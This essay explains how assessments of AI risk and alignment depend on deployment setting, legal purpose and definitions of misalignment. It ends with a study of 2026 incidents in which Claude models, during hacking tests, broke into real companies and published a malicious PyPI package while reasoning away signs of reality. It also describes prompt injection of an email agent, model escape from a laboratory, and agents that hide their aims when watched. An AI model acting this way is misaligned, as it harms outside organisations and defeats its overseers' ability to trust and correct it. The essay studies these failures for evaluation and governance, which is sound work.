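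The laboratory's computers have no outside connection, and the staff don't attack anyone. The remaining danger is that someone steals the model or it escapes, after which a year's harm would be the same as for downloadable weights. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that an advanced system could do serious harm in this way before its release, perhaps by manipulating the people testing it or exploiting flaws in the hardware. In one case, researchers sent data from a computer with no Wi-Fi card or network connection by making a memory card act as a wireless transmitter. The laboratory's expected harm is low only because the assumed chance of escape or theft is 0.01%. At 10%, the expected harm would be $6 million, the same as for the agent.

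The agent reads a company's email and holds its administrator passwords. Attackers send it 50 emails with hidden instructions, and it follows 10% of them. Far fewer people attack the agent than use the downloadable model for attacks, but the agent is already inside the company's defences, so w is 100%, and each success costs $2 million. The company therefore loses $10 million, and ten companies with the same agent would together lose as much as everyone loses to the downloadable model.

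An assessor who tolerates expected losses of up to $1 million would call the model safe in the product and the laboratory, and unsafe in the other two settings. More thorough testing of the model wouldn't remove the difference, because even someone who knew how it would respond to every possible input would need to know which inputs it will get, what its outputs can affect and what other people have done to limit the damage.

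In practice, assessors rarely know these quantities well. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor considered monitoring a potential advantage of models that only their developers can run, because spotting a bad account after hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request in isolation. But they found no reliable evidence of how well monitoring was working, because developers disclosed so little. An assessor who doesn't know whether safeguards stop 99% or 90% of attacks can't say whether the product in the example causes $600,000 or $6 million of harm a year.

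### Better defences and equivalent tools

The same capability is less dangerous when its targets are better defended. If companies fixed enough of their software to reduce w from 10% to 1%, the expected harm from the downloadable model would fall from $60 million to $6 million, although the model would still score 60% on the test. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want red teams to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They doubt developers have much incentive to do this work, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent would have to release the model knowing about it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

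Attackers may also have other tools. The marginal risk of a release is the difference it makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose people can already download a rival model that scores 55% on the same test. The 10,000 attackers would succeed 550 times with the rival and 600 times with the new model. Attackers would do $60 million of damage with the new model, but its marginal risk is the 50 additional successful attacks, or $5 million.

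Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop a framework for such comparisons. In 2024, they and their collaborators used it to judge that models with open weights added little risk from the automated detection of software flaws, but a substantial risk of intimate images made without consent. The cybersecurity judgement was about the models and defences of its time. Models have since become far better at hacking, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a model released now.

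Marginal risk is the right quantity for someone who can decide on only one release, but it can mislead when many developers rely on it. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each raising the best available score by five points, until it has gone from 10% to 60%. Each release adds 50 successful attacks a year, or $5 million of harm, which its developer may reasonably call small. Together the ten releases add $50 million a year. If two developers plan to release equally capable models on the same day, each can point out that its own release will make no difference.

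The result therefore depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* states its alternative explicitly. The author guesses that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such weights and developers put strong safeguards on the models they keep. The number would be smaller if the safeguards on closed models were poor. The post also argues that open weights can reduce the larger risk of AI taking over, by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of the danger. Counting takeover risk as well as bioweapons risk could therefore change the assessment of the same release from harmful to beneficial.

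### One scaffold, three models

There is some evidence that the same surrounding software doesn't always affect a model's test results in the same way. If so, assessors can't easily test a model once and then adjust the result for its setting.

Every score already includes a choice of scaffold. *AI as systems, not just models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the number a developer reports for a model is roughly

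φ_reported(m) ≈ max φ(s), over all systems s in S(m),

where S(m) contains the systems that people could build on the model m, and φ(s) is the score of one such system. In practice, the developer can report only the best system it has tried. A better scaffold may beat it, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow test. An ordinary product may also do much worse than the reported score.

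Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S the scaffold and C the context, including the users, the task and the people overseeing it. They imagine two clinics that use the same model. One passes on its first answer to any question about medicines. The other's scaffold makes the model ask about the patient's history, allergies and current drugs before it recommends anything. The clinics may get very different advice from identical weights, and no test of the weights alone could reveal which clinic has the more careful system.

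The researchers then tested how three real models respond to four scaffolds, each of which was only a set of written instructions. One set up a plain chatbot, one told the model to ask clarifying questions, and one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The last told it to help users check its answer by stating its uncertainty, its assumptions and ways to verify the answer. The researchers put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to each model under each scaffold, which produced 180 transcripts. Two raters scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which scaffold was used.

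Twelve of the questions left out information that a good answer would need. These are the average scores on those twelve:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Scaffold for checking answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum on every question and did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored lower with them, although the differences between its scores under the four scaffolds may be due to chance.

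If scaffolds had fixed effects, a system's behaviour would be a sum, f(M, S) = g(M) + h(S), and a scaffold that added 1.58 points to one model would add 1.58 to any other. The results for Claude and GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with this. A company that tests a safeguard on one model therefore can't assume that it will work on another, even one with similar benchmark scores. Evaluating 5 models with 20 scaffolds would take about 25 tests if the separate effects could be added up, but may require testing all 100 combinations if they can't.

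The experiment is small, and helping users check an answer is only one part of safety. Written instructions are also a narrow kind of scaffold, and the results might be different for tools, memory or filters outside the model. The flat average also doesn't mean that GPT-4o is unable to follow the instructions. In an illustrative conversation in the same paper, which was not part of the experiment, GPT-4o states its confidence and assumptions and suggests a blood test.

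Existing benchmarks would not have predicted any of this. In a separate audit of 16 benchmarks, Vishwarupe and colleagues found none that measured whether a model helps users check its output. They recommend replacing claims such as "model M is aligned" with claims about how M scores on particular qualities, under a particular scaffold and in a particular context.

One objection is that if every product needs its own evaluation, nobody will be able to compare models. One proposed response is to test all models with the same few standard scaffolds. That would make comparisons fairer, but most customers will use other scaffolds. For those products, an assessor has to test the actual combination of model and scaffold, or show that the verdict would be the same under any scaffold people are likely to build. The second option is realistic mainly for models too weak to do much harm with any scaffold.

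### Intended purpose in law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates software both by what it can do and by what people use it for.

For most AI systems, the risk class under the EU AI Act depends on the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including its context and conditions. Software that detects smiles can fall into several classes without any change to its code or accuracy. A camera that uses it to take a picture when everyone is smiling is not a high-risk system. If a company sells the software for inferring shoppers' emotions from their faces, it is generally high-risk, and the company must manage its risks, document it and allow for human oversight. The Act prohibits using it to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

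The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a customer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the duties of a provider. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* notes that car makers, similarly, must account for failures from "ordinary abuse" even when a contract forbids it.

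Medical-device law has worked this way for much longer. In the EU, an app is a medical device if its maker intends it to detect heart disease, but not if it is meant to count steps for general fitness. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in class III, the strictest, if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm. Under American law, whether a product is a device depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for labelling it. Regulators can infer this intent from advertising and other circumstances, so a company can't always escape the rules by printing a disclaimer.

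Intended purpose is a poor guide to a general-purpose model, which may write poems, diagnose illnesses and find software flaws. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise such thresholds, and call the 10^26 figure that policymakers seemed to be settling on in 2024 rather arbitrary. The amount of computation is at best a rough sign of capability, and the Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model to the group on its own initiative, and can consider how many businesses and individuals use the model when deciding, so even the rules for models take some account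 of the setting.

The Act mostly does not cover a model in an isolated laboratory, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Korzekwa's objection applies here, since a sufficiently capable model could do harm before anyone sells it.

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and its duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

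The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay criticises the Act for largely leaving providers to assess their own risks, and would have the organisations that deploy AI assess each use. Those organisations know their own settings best, but if anyone can download a model, there may be no such organisation to do the assessment. The US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes those with open weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. For these models, a review before release may be the only chance to act on test results, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

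## Whether alignment depends on what a system believes and intends

Under the EU's rules, the relevant intentions are those of the company that provides a system. Several definitions of alignment depend instead on the system's own intentions, which no score or transcript records directly. Others depend only on what the system does, or on what happens as a result.

Suppose Nora asks an AI agent to free up space on her laptop, which holds the only copies of her wedding photos. The job could go in any of these ways:

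- The misled agent deletes a folder labelled "duplicates". Nora had put the wedding photos in it by accident.
- The unlucky agent moves the photos to an external drive, as she asked, and the drive fails a week later.
- The blocked agent knows that a folder holds her only copies, but tries to delete it so that it can report more space freed. A file lock stops it.
- The deterred agent would happily do the same, but it predicts that she would notice. It leaves the photos alone and does the job properly.

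| Agent | Judged by outcome | Judged by conduct | Judged by aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misled | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Unlucky | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Blocked | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Deterred | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |

The deterred agent is a problem for anyone who relies on tests, because it acts exactly as an agent that cared about the photos would. If it kept its reasons out of its chain of thought, the two agents' transcripts could match too.

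*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This covers both a model that lies in pursuit of a deeper goal and one that misses the point and advises somebody who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior", also starts from what models did. By contrast, the definition in *Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AI safety and security, depends on what the system knows. A system is misaligned if it takes actions that it knows the developer didn't intend, whereas harm that it causes without realising is a mistake.

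### Trying to do what somebody wants

In a widely used definition from 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned in this sense, even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build a misaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

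Christiano made the definition narrow to separate getting a system to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. Supporters of this division argue that it isolates the most urgent part, because a powerful system that means well will make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Others doubt that this part includes all the urgent problems. For instance, a well-meaning system could give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement failed to keep up.

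The definition doesn't specify why A is trying. A plumber who fixes a tap is trying to do what the customer wants, whether out of kindness or for the fee. On that reading, even the deterred agent is aligned, since doing the job properly is its best way of getting a good report. The table lists it as misaligned because most people who define alignment by aims want the system to keep that aim when the user stops looking.

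The line between misunderstanding what H wants and pursuing something else is also unclear. Suppose a system infers people's wishes from their behaviour, and concludes that Nora wants to be rid of the wedding photos because she never opens them. It might be trying to do what she wants and failing, or it might have a goal of its own that it labels "what Nora wants". Christiano accepted that the definition was imprecise and that it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. Christiano also thought that a system's aim can't be inferred from its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to conclude that reproduction is what motivates them.

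### Misalignment that nobody can observe

Anthropic's August 2026 definition, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, treats misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, rather than a property of the whole system. Misalignment in this sense need not be observable. A model might scheme within a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one word or part of a word. This counts as misalignment because the scheming influences the output, even if the output looks benign.

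A computation has to meet two conditions to be misaligned. The first is that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. Anthropic allows that such an understanding might require interpretability tools, which show what a network is computing, that are more powerful than any that exist. The reasonable person is therefore hypothetical. Even full understanding would resolve only disagreements about facts. Two reasonable people could both know exactly why a model told a dying man a comforting lie and still disagree about whether the lie was unethical.

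The second condition is that the computation influences the model's output or could plausibly do so. This excludes idle processing, such as working out how a fraud would go with no chance of using the answer. A deceptive plan that did not affect the output on one occasion still counts if it could plausibly have done so, and the verdict therefore depends partly on what the model would do in circumstances that did not arise.

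On Mowshowitz's reading, an honest mistake isn't misalignment, and neither is a lack of ability or information. By that standard the misled agent isn't misaligned, because someone who fully understood its computation would see an ordinary attempt to clear out duplicates. Cases between ignorance and malice are harder to judge. An agent might delete the folder without opening it because checking would take time, even though the folder's size should have made it suspicious. It didn't know about the photos, but a reasonable person might well object to the way it avoided finding out.

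Mowshowitz likes the definition but wants several changes, including replacing "constitution" with a broader term so that the definition also works for models from other developers. He would also require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified on reflection, because there can be good reasons to break a law or depart from a constitution, and sometimes every available option involves something objectionable.

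Mowshowitz also passes on Nate Soares's objection that a system can bring about a misaligned state without having been misaligned itself, for example by being sloppy when it launches a team of subagents or trains a new model. Anthropic's definition classifies this as a failure of execution that leads to misalignment later. That usage is coherent, but an assessor who follows it can rule out misalignment in today's model without ruling out a disaster that starts with that model. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the risk report's account of how misalignment could cause a catastrophe concentrates on intentional harm. A system that pursues its own ends may do great damage incidentally, as Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agents mostly did in the events around the Hugging Face hack.

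The definition applies to single computations, so Anthropic uses further terms to describe a whole model. It calls misalignment "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it occurs under conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss it. Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since it might occur when the model is confident nobody is testing it or when it has a lot to gain. A model that misbehaves only then could be worse than one that misbehaves often, because people would catch the frequent misbehaviour sooner.

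This definition makes the determination thesis false for alignment more or less by stipulation, since different computations can produce the same output. Assessors still have to reach their verdicts from what they can observe. Anthropic connects what assessors observe to alignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are probably bad at undermining oversight without leaving signs. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now. But the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise evaluations and hide those capabilities.

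### Judging by results

Outcomes are much easier to observe than computations. In November 2026, however, Gerrit Großmann argued in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that they cannot establish misalignment by themselves. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An aligned system can cause harm by accident or through events outside it, and a misaligned system can fail to cause any.
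2. Harm alone therefore doesn't show that a system was misaligned. It would have to be harm that conflicts with what people intended.
3. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed.
4. Unless somebody settles which intention counts before the outcome is known, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended.
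5. "Misalignment" then becomes an explanation for every failure, and nobody can test whether it is true.

Großmann imagines that in 2000 an AI system invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Given what people knew and wanted at the time, this might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers contributed to severe harm decades later, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a definition based on outcomes. Whether it counted as aligned would also depend on when people judged it.

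This is a good argument against defining misalignment by outcomes, but outcomes can still be evidence of misalignment. Suppose careful agents lose a user's photos in 1 job out of 10,000, and agents that care only about the space they report lose them in 1 out of 100. If only one agent in 1,000 is of the second type, careful agents will still cause about ten out of every eleven losses. One loss should make Nora more suspicious without convincing her, but three losses from the same agent would be very hard to attribute to bad luck.

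Großmann proposes judging a system against intentions or other targets that people fix in advance. Written instructions leave out too much to serve as those targets. Nora asked for more space, and deleting her wedding photos creates it. But there is presumably a fact about whether she would have agreed to that if asked beforehand, and this fact doesn't depend on how the job turned out. Evaluators can learn such facts by asking people before running any tests.

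### Negligence and the guilty mind

Großmann compares judging alignment by outcomes with judging negligence in hindsight. Courts in negligence cases are supposed to judge an action by what was knowable at the time, not simply by whether it ended badly. A driver who was watching the road and driving at a sensible speed isn't negligent just because a child ran out from behind a van, and a driver who was texting was careless even if the road was empty.

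The comparison with negligence fits definitions by conduct better than definitions by aim. A court in a negligence case asks whether a driver took the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and a driver with the best of intentions can fail that test. Anthropic's definition also appeals to a reasonable person, but one who knows everything relevant, including what went on inside the model, whereas the reasonable driver knows only what the real driver could have known. An incompetent but sincere agent could therefore be careless by the negligence standard and still not be misaligned by Anthropic's.

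Criminal law gives more weight to the state of mind. For most serious crimes, prosecutors have to prove both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Someone who leaves a restaurant with another customer's umbrella is a thief if they knew it was someone else's and meant to keep it, but not if they mistook it for their own. Security footage might be identical in both cases, so it could not establish guilt by itself.

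Courts can't observe intentions directly, so they infer them from what people say and do. If a customer leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella, a court can consider whether they own a similar one and whether they turned back when the waiter called after them. Behavioural evidence is therefore still useful if alignment is defined by a system's aims, but even a great deal of it could suggest an intention that isn't there or miss one that is.

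The comparison fails for the deterred agent. Courts don't punish people for intentions alone, and even an attempted crime requires some act towards committing it. The deterred agent has done nothing that a court could try it for, yet it could count as misaligned under Anthropic's definition because of what it computed. The difference is justified because a court has to decide whether somebody deserves punishment for what they did, whereas an assessor mainly wants to know what a system will do next, and a plan it didn't carry out this week is relevant to that.

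### The behaviourist reply

In a May 2025 blog post, the researcher Beren Millidge suggested, while admitting uncertainty, that people would be less confused if they stopped asking what AI systems truly want. Millidge was criticizing the worry that an AI might only mimic human values without "truly caring" about them, and compared it to the dispute over whether language models truly understand anything, where it is hard to say what observation would convince a doubter. People mostly understand how these machines work but can't see how their own minds work by introspection, so they may assume that human wanting is something deeper.

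Millidge would rather talk about reward functions, value functions and the behaviour that results from them. A reward function scores outcomes, and a value function estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a given state. In these terms, a system's "wants" are the end states it optimises towards. Anyone who claims that a system cares about human values should predict how, in some situation, it would act differently from one that only mimics caring.

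Many developers train a separate reward model and use it to shape a language model. Millidge argues that this reward model essentially defines the finished system's values, assuming the system is a strong optimiser. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because the reward model shows what training favoured, and the system may have learned something else that scored well during training, as humans did under evolution. Examining the reward model is still a sensible suggestion, but it can't replace finding out what the trained system pursues.

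Millidge makes an exception for deception. If a system acts well while secretly following some other value function, observing its behaviour isn't enough, and researchers have to take the system apart and test the pieces. A stricter behaviourist would allow no exception, and might argue as follows:

1. The point of calling a system aligned or misaligned is to help people decide what to do with it.
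2. Those decisions depend on how the system would behave.
3. If two systems would behave alike in every situation, no decision could turn on the difference between them.
4. So a difference in "true" values that never shows in any behaviour isn't worth judging.

### The perfect pretender

An agent that makes payments for a bank might want to move the bank's money to an account it controls, yet act well in every situation it will ever meet. The bank's customers would lose nothing, and the agent's test results would be perfect. Anyone who defines alignment by aims would call the agent misaligned. A strict behaviourist would ask whether it would act badly in any situation, including those it never meets.

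Suppose first that the agent would not steal, because no evidence can shake its belief that someone is watching. This agent is like the version of Birch whose bug made it expect an auditor every time, and a software update that corrected its belief would turn it into a thief. The bank therefore has a use for the information that its agent secretly wants the money, and the behaviourist argument is weaker here than it looks.

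A behaviourist can accept this by counting changes to the system among the situations in which it might behave differently. The second premise then covers how the agent would behave after an update, and the pretender no longer matches the honest agent. This is reasonable, but the behaviourist then gives up the idea that inputs and outputs are enough, because an update's effect depends on how the system works inside.

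Suppose that no input, update or further training would ever lead a bank's payment agent to steal. It is then hard to see what someone would add by saying that the agent still wants the money. A bank doesn't need its payment software to like it, although people do care about sincerity for its own sake in some relationships. Most would be hurt to learn that a friend had always despised them, even if the friend would have stayed kind forever.

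In the other version of the case, the agent would steal if the bank's transaction logs ever stopped recording, and over ten years of service they never do. Its actual behaviour is still perfect. A behaviourist who looks only at what the agent in fact does has to call it aligned, while one who looks at dispositions agrees with the supporters of definitions by aim that it isn't. The second view is much more plausible, because nobody knew in advance that the logs would keep working. If they had a 1% chance of failing each year and the agent would have taken $50 million, then over ten years the chance of a theft was

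1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%,

and the expected loss was about $4.8 million. The bank was lucky, in the same way as the driver who texted on an empty road. Judging by outcomes in hindsight can be too kind as well as too harsh.

A bad disposition can also be unimportant because it would show only in far-fetched situations. Nearly every decent person would steal in some situation, such as when kidnappers threaten their children. If one such situation were enough to make someone or something "misaligned", the word would apply to nearly every person and system. An assessor therefore has to consider how likely the situation is, how bad the act would be, and whether the system could bring the situation about. For example, an agent that would steal when logging fails is more worrying if it can switch logging off.

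### What believing and intending would amount to

Most of these judgements about alignment use words like "knows", "wants" and "tries", and some people object that a language model can't do these things. If the words imply conscious experience, then claims about misalignment are at least as uncertain as claims about whether machines are conscious. A functional reading avoids this problem because it defines beliefs and intentions by their role in producing behaviour.

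On such a reading, an agent believes that a folder contains duplicates only if it has an internal state that responds to evidence about the folder and guides what it does. That state should have similar effects when someone words the request differently or sets another task with the same folder, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. An intention has to last through several steps and survive obstacles. If the blocked agent looks for another way to delete the photos when it meets the file lock, it has an intention in this sense. The evidence of an intention is weaker if the agent moves on.

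A model's statements about itself are not enough to establish what it believes or intends. A language model can write "I believe these are duplicates" because the sentence fits the conversation or the character it is playing, whether or not that belief guides its actions. After studying hacking incidents that involved its models, Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with the evidence altered, to see whether their actions changed.

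Changing the evidence is a natural way to test for beliefs and aims together, which is necessary because a single action rarely identifies either. An agent may delete a folder because it believes the contents are duplicates and wants to help, or because it knows they are not and wants to report a big number. Suppose evaluators repeat Nora's job under different conditions:

| Condition | Agent that wants to protect her photos | Agent that wants to report as much space as possible |
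| --- | --- | --- |
| The folder appears to hold duplicates | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A note says these are the only copies, and Nora will check | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The same note, but Nora won't check | Keeps it | Deletes it |

Only the last condition separates the two agents, and only if they believe what the evaluators tell them. If the second agent suspects that someone will check after all, it keeps the folder and looks just like the first. Conclusions about what a system wants therefore depend on assumptions about what it believes, and vice versa. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem generalises this problem.

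A functional reading also doesn't require a model to pursue the same goals everywhere. It may pursue different ones in different conversations, which is a good reason to apply the term "misaligned" to a computation in a particular context, as Anthropic does. Anthropic calls a model "coherently" misaligned if it is working towards some goal or set of preferences that people disfavour, and incoherently misaligned otherwise. Mowshowitz presumes that "coherent" must be a loose standard here, comparable to a relatively coherent person acting strategically, since no mind at current levels of capability is likely to be fully coherent.

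The functional reading also helps with the system that decided Nora wanted to be rid of her photos. If someone tells it that she wants to keep them, and it believes this and stops, it had probably been mistaken about what she wanted. If it keeps deleting them after every correction, it was pursuing a goal of its own that it called "what Nora wants".

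## The 2026 Claude hacking incidents: one set of transcripts, two verdicts

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on how the tests were set up, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. Less than six weeks later it judged the same conduct misaligned.

The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access. They had been through their normal safety training but, as is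 usual in such tests, ran without Anthropic's misuse classifiers.

Anthropic went looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had turned up three incidents, involving six runs:

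- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target. In four runs it then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, broke into its systems and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.
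- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

### The July verdict

On July 30 Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. It added that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. Its argument went roughly as follows:

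1. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a target.
2. The models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were part of the exercise.
3. Whether an action is aligned depends on how the model understands its situation.
4. None of the models pursued a goal of its own.
5. So the incidents were mostly a failure of the test setup.

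Some of the facts Anthropic published that day fit this argument badly. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but it never stopped because of that. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but later dismissed the concern. It did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the whole thing.

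Mythos 5 also had to work hard to publish anything. It needed an email address to register an account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to get money to pay for a number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. It wrote that these efforts "fall short of ideal behavior" regardless of what the model believed. So even in July, Anthropic excused the break-ins because of what the models believed, but judged part of Mythos 5's conduct without regard to its beliefs.

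Anthropic found the research model's behaviour the most encouraging, since it was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop on its own. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

### What Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic gave its second verdict on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now named two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could lead to harm. Mythos 5's case worried Anthropic most, and its researchers tested that model's supposed belief in several ways.

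They first took each result that the model's tools had returned during the incident, showed it without context to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of cases. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

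These percentages are not quite comparable, because the copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original model could pass over the question. Counting only the cases where the original model addressed it makes little difference, though, since it called the evidence real in only about 1.5% of them. A more serious objection is that only the original model knew that the prompt had ruled out internet access. That was a good reason to doubt signs of reality, and an unbiased reader who knew this might have doubted them too.

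But it would not have been a good reason for ever. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and that the model then meets a series of independent signs, each twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After n signs, the odds that the internet is real are

2^n / 1,000.

The odds are about even after 10 signs and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of reality after 20. These numbers are invented, and real signs are rarely independent. Still, a prompt can be a much better excuse for early mistakes than for well over a thousand actions without a lasting change of mind.

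Mythos 5 moved the other way. Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the malicious package, around action 70 of nearly 1,900, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Later the testing software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary, as it did whenever the transcript grew too long, and the figure rose to about 40%. The model's accumulated work seems to have made it more confident that its actions would not affect real systems.

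Its answers also depended on things unrelated to whether the internet was real. In one comparison, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then claimed that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. The only new information it had received was the request to justify continuing, though people can also honestly revise an estimate on reflection.

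#### Editing the evidence

Questions elicit a model's stated beliefs. To test whether those beliefs affected Mythos 5's actions, the researchers edited the tool outputs in the transcript to look either more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns while another Claude model simulated the results. They did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the package.

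At action 67, signs that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs across conditions. The differences between conditions were not significant at either action. In one run, the model noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

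This bears on the July argument. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often, but it did not.

A blunter edit, one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route in every run. In 22% of runs, though, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So whether the target was real made some difference to the model, but it seems to have treated any doubt that it was real as permission to attack. This is close to the legal concept of recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If an agent attacks targets that it accurately judges to have a 5% chance of being real, about one in twenty of its attacks will hit a real system.

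The model's own earlier activity may also have made it more likely to continue. In another set of re-runs, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity came after the message. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum" also biased how the model interpreted new evidence.

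#### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, one of which describes the model's activations in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated before 234 of its actions, and in 44 of those cases (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. With another tool, Anthropic found internal signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

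Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down, partly because the first tool's output can include fabrications. That tool also described 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers as rationalisations, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But a model arguing that its environment is simulated is building a justification even if it believes the argument. None of the tests produced evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading.

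### The model that stopped and the model that asked no questions

The other two models had different weaknesses. The table compares what each model wrote about its target with how it responded when the researchers edited the transcript.

| Model | What it said about the target | Evidence that had little or no effect | Evidence that stopped the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Signs that the internet was real | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet |
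| Internal research model | It was simulated, until the model recognised a company | The name of a real company | A sentence placed in the model's reasoning that said the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | A registration record for a years-old business | A note from the operator forbidding access |
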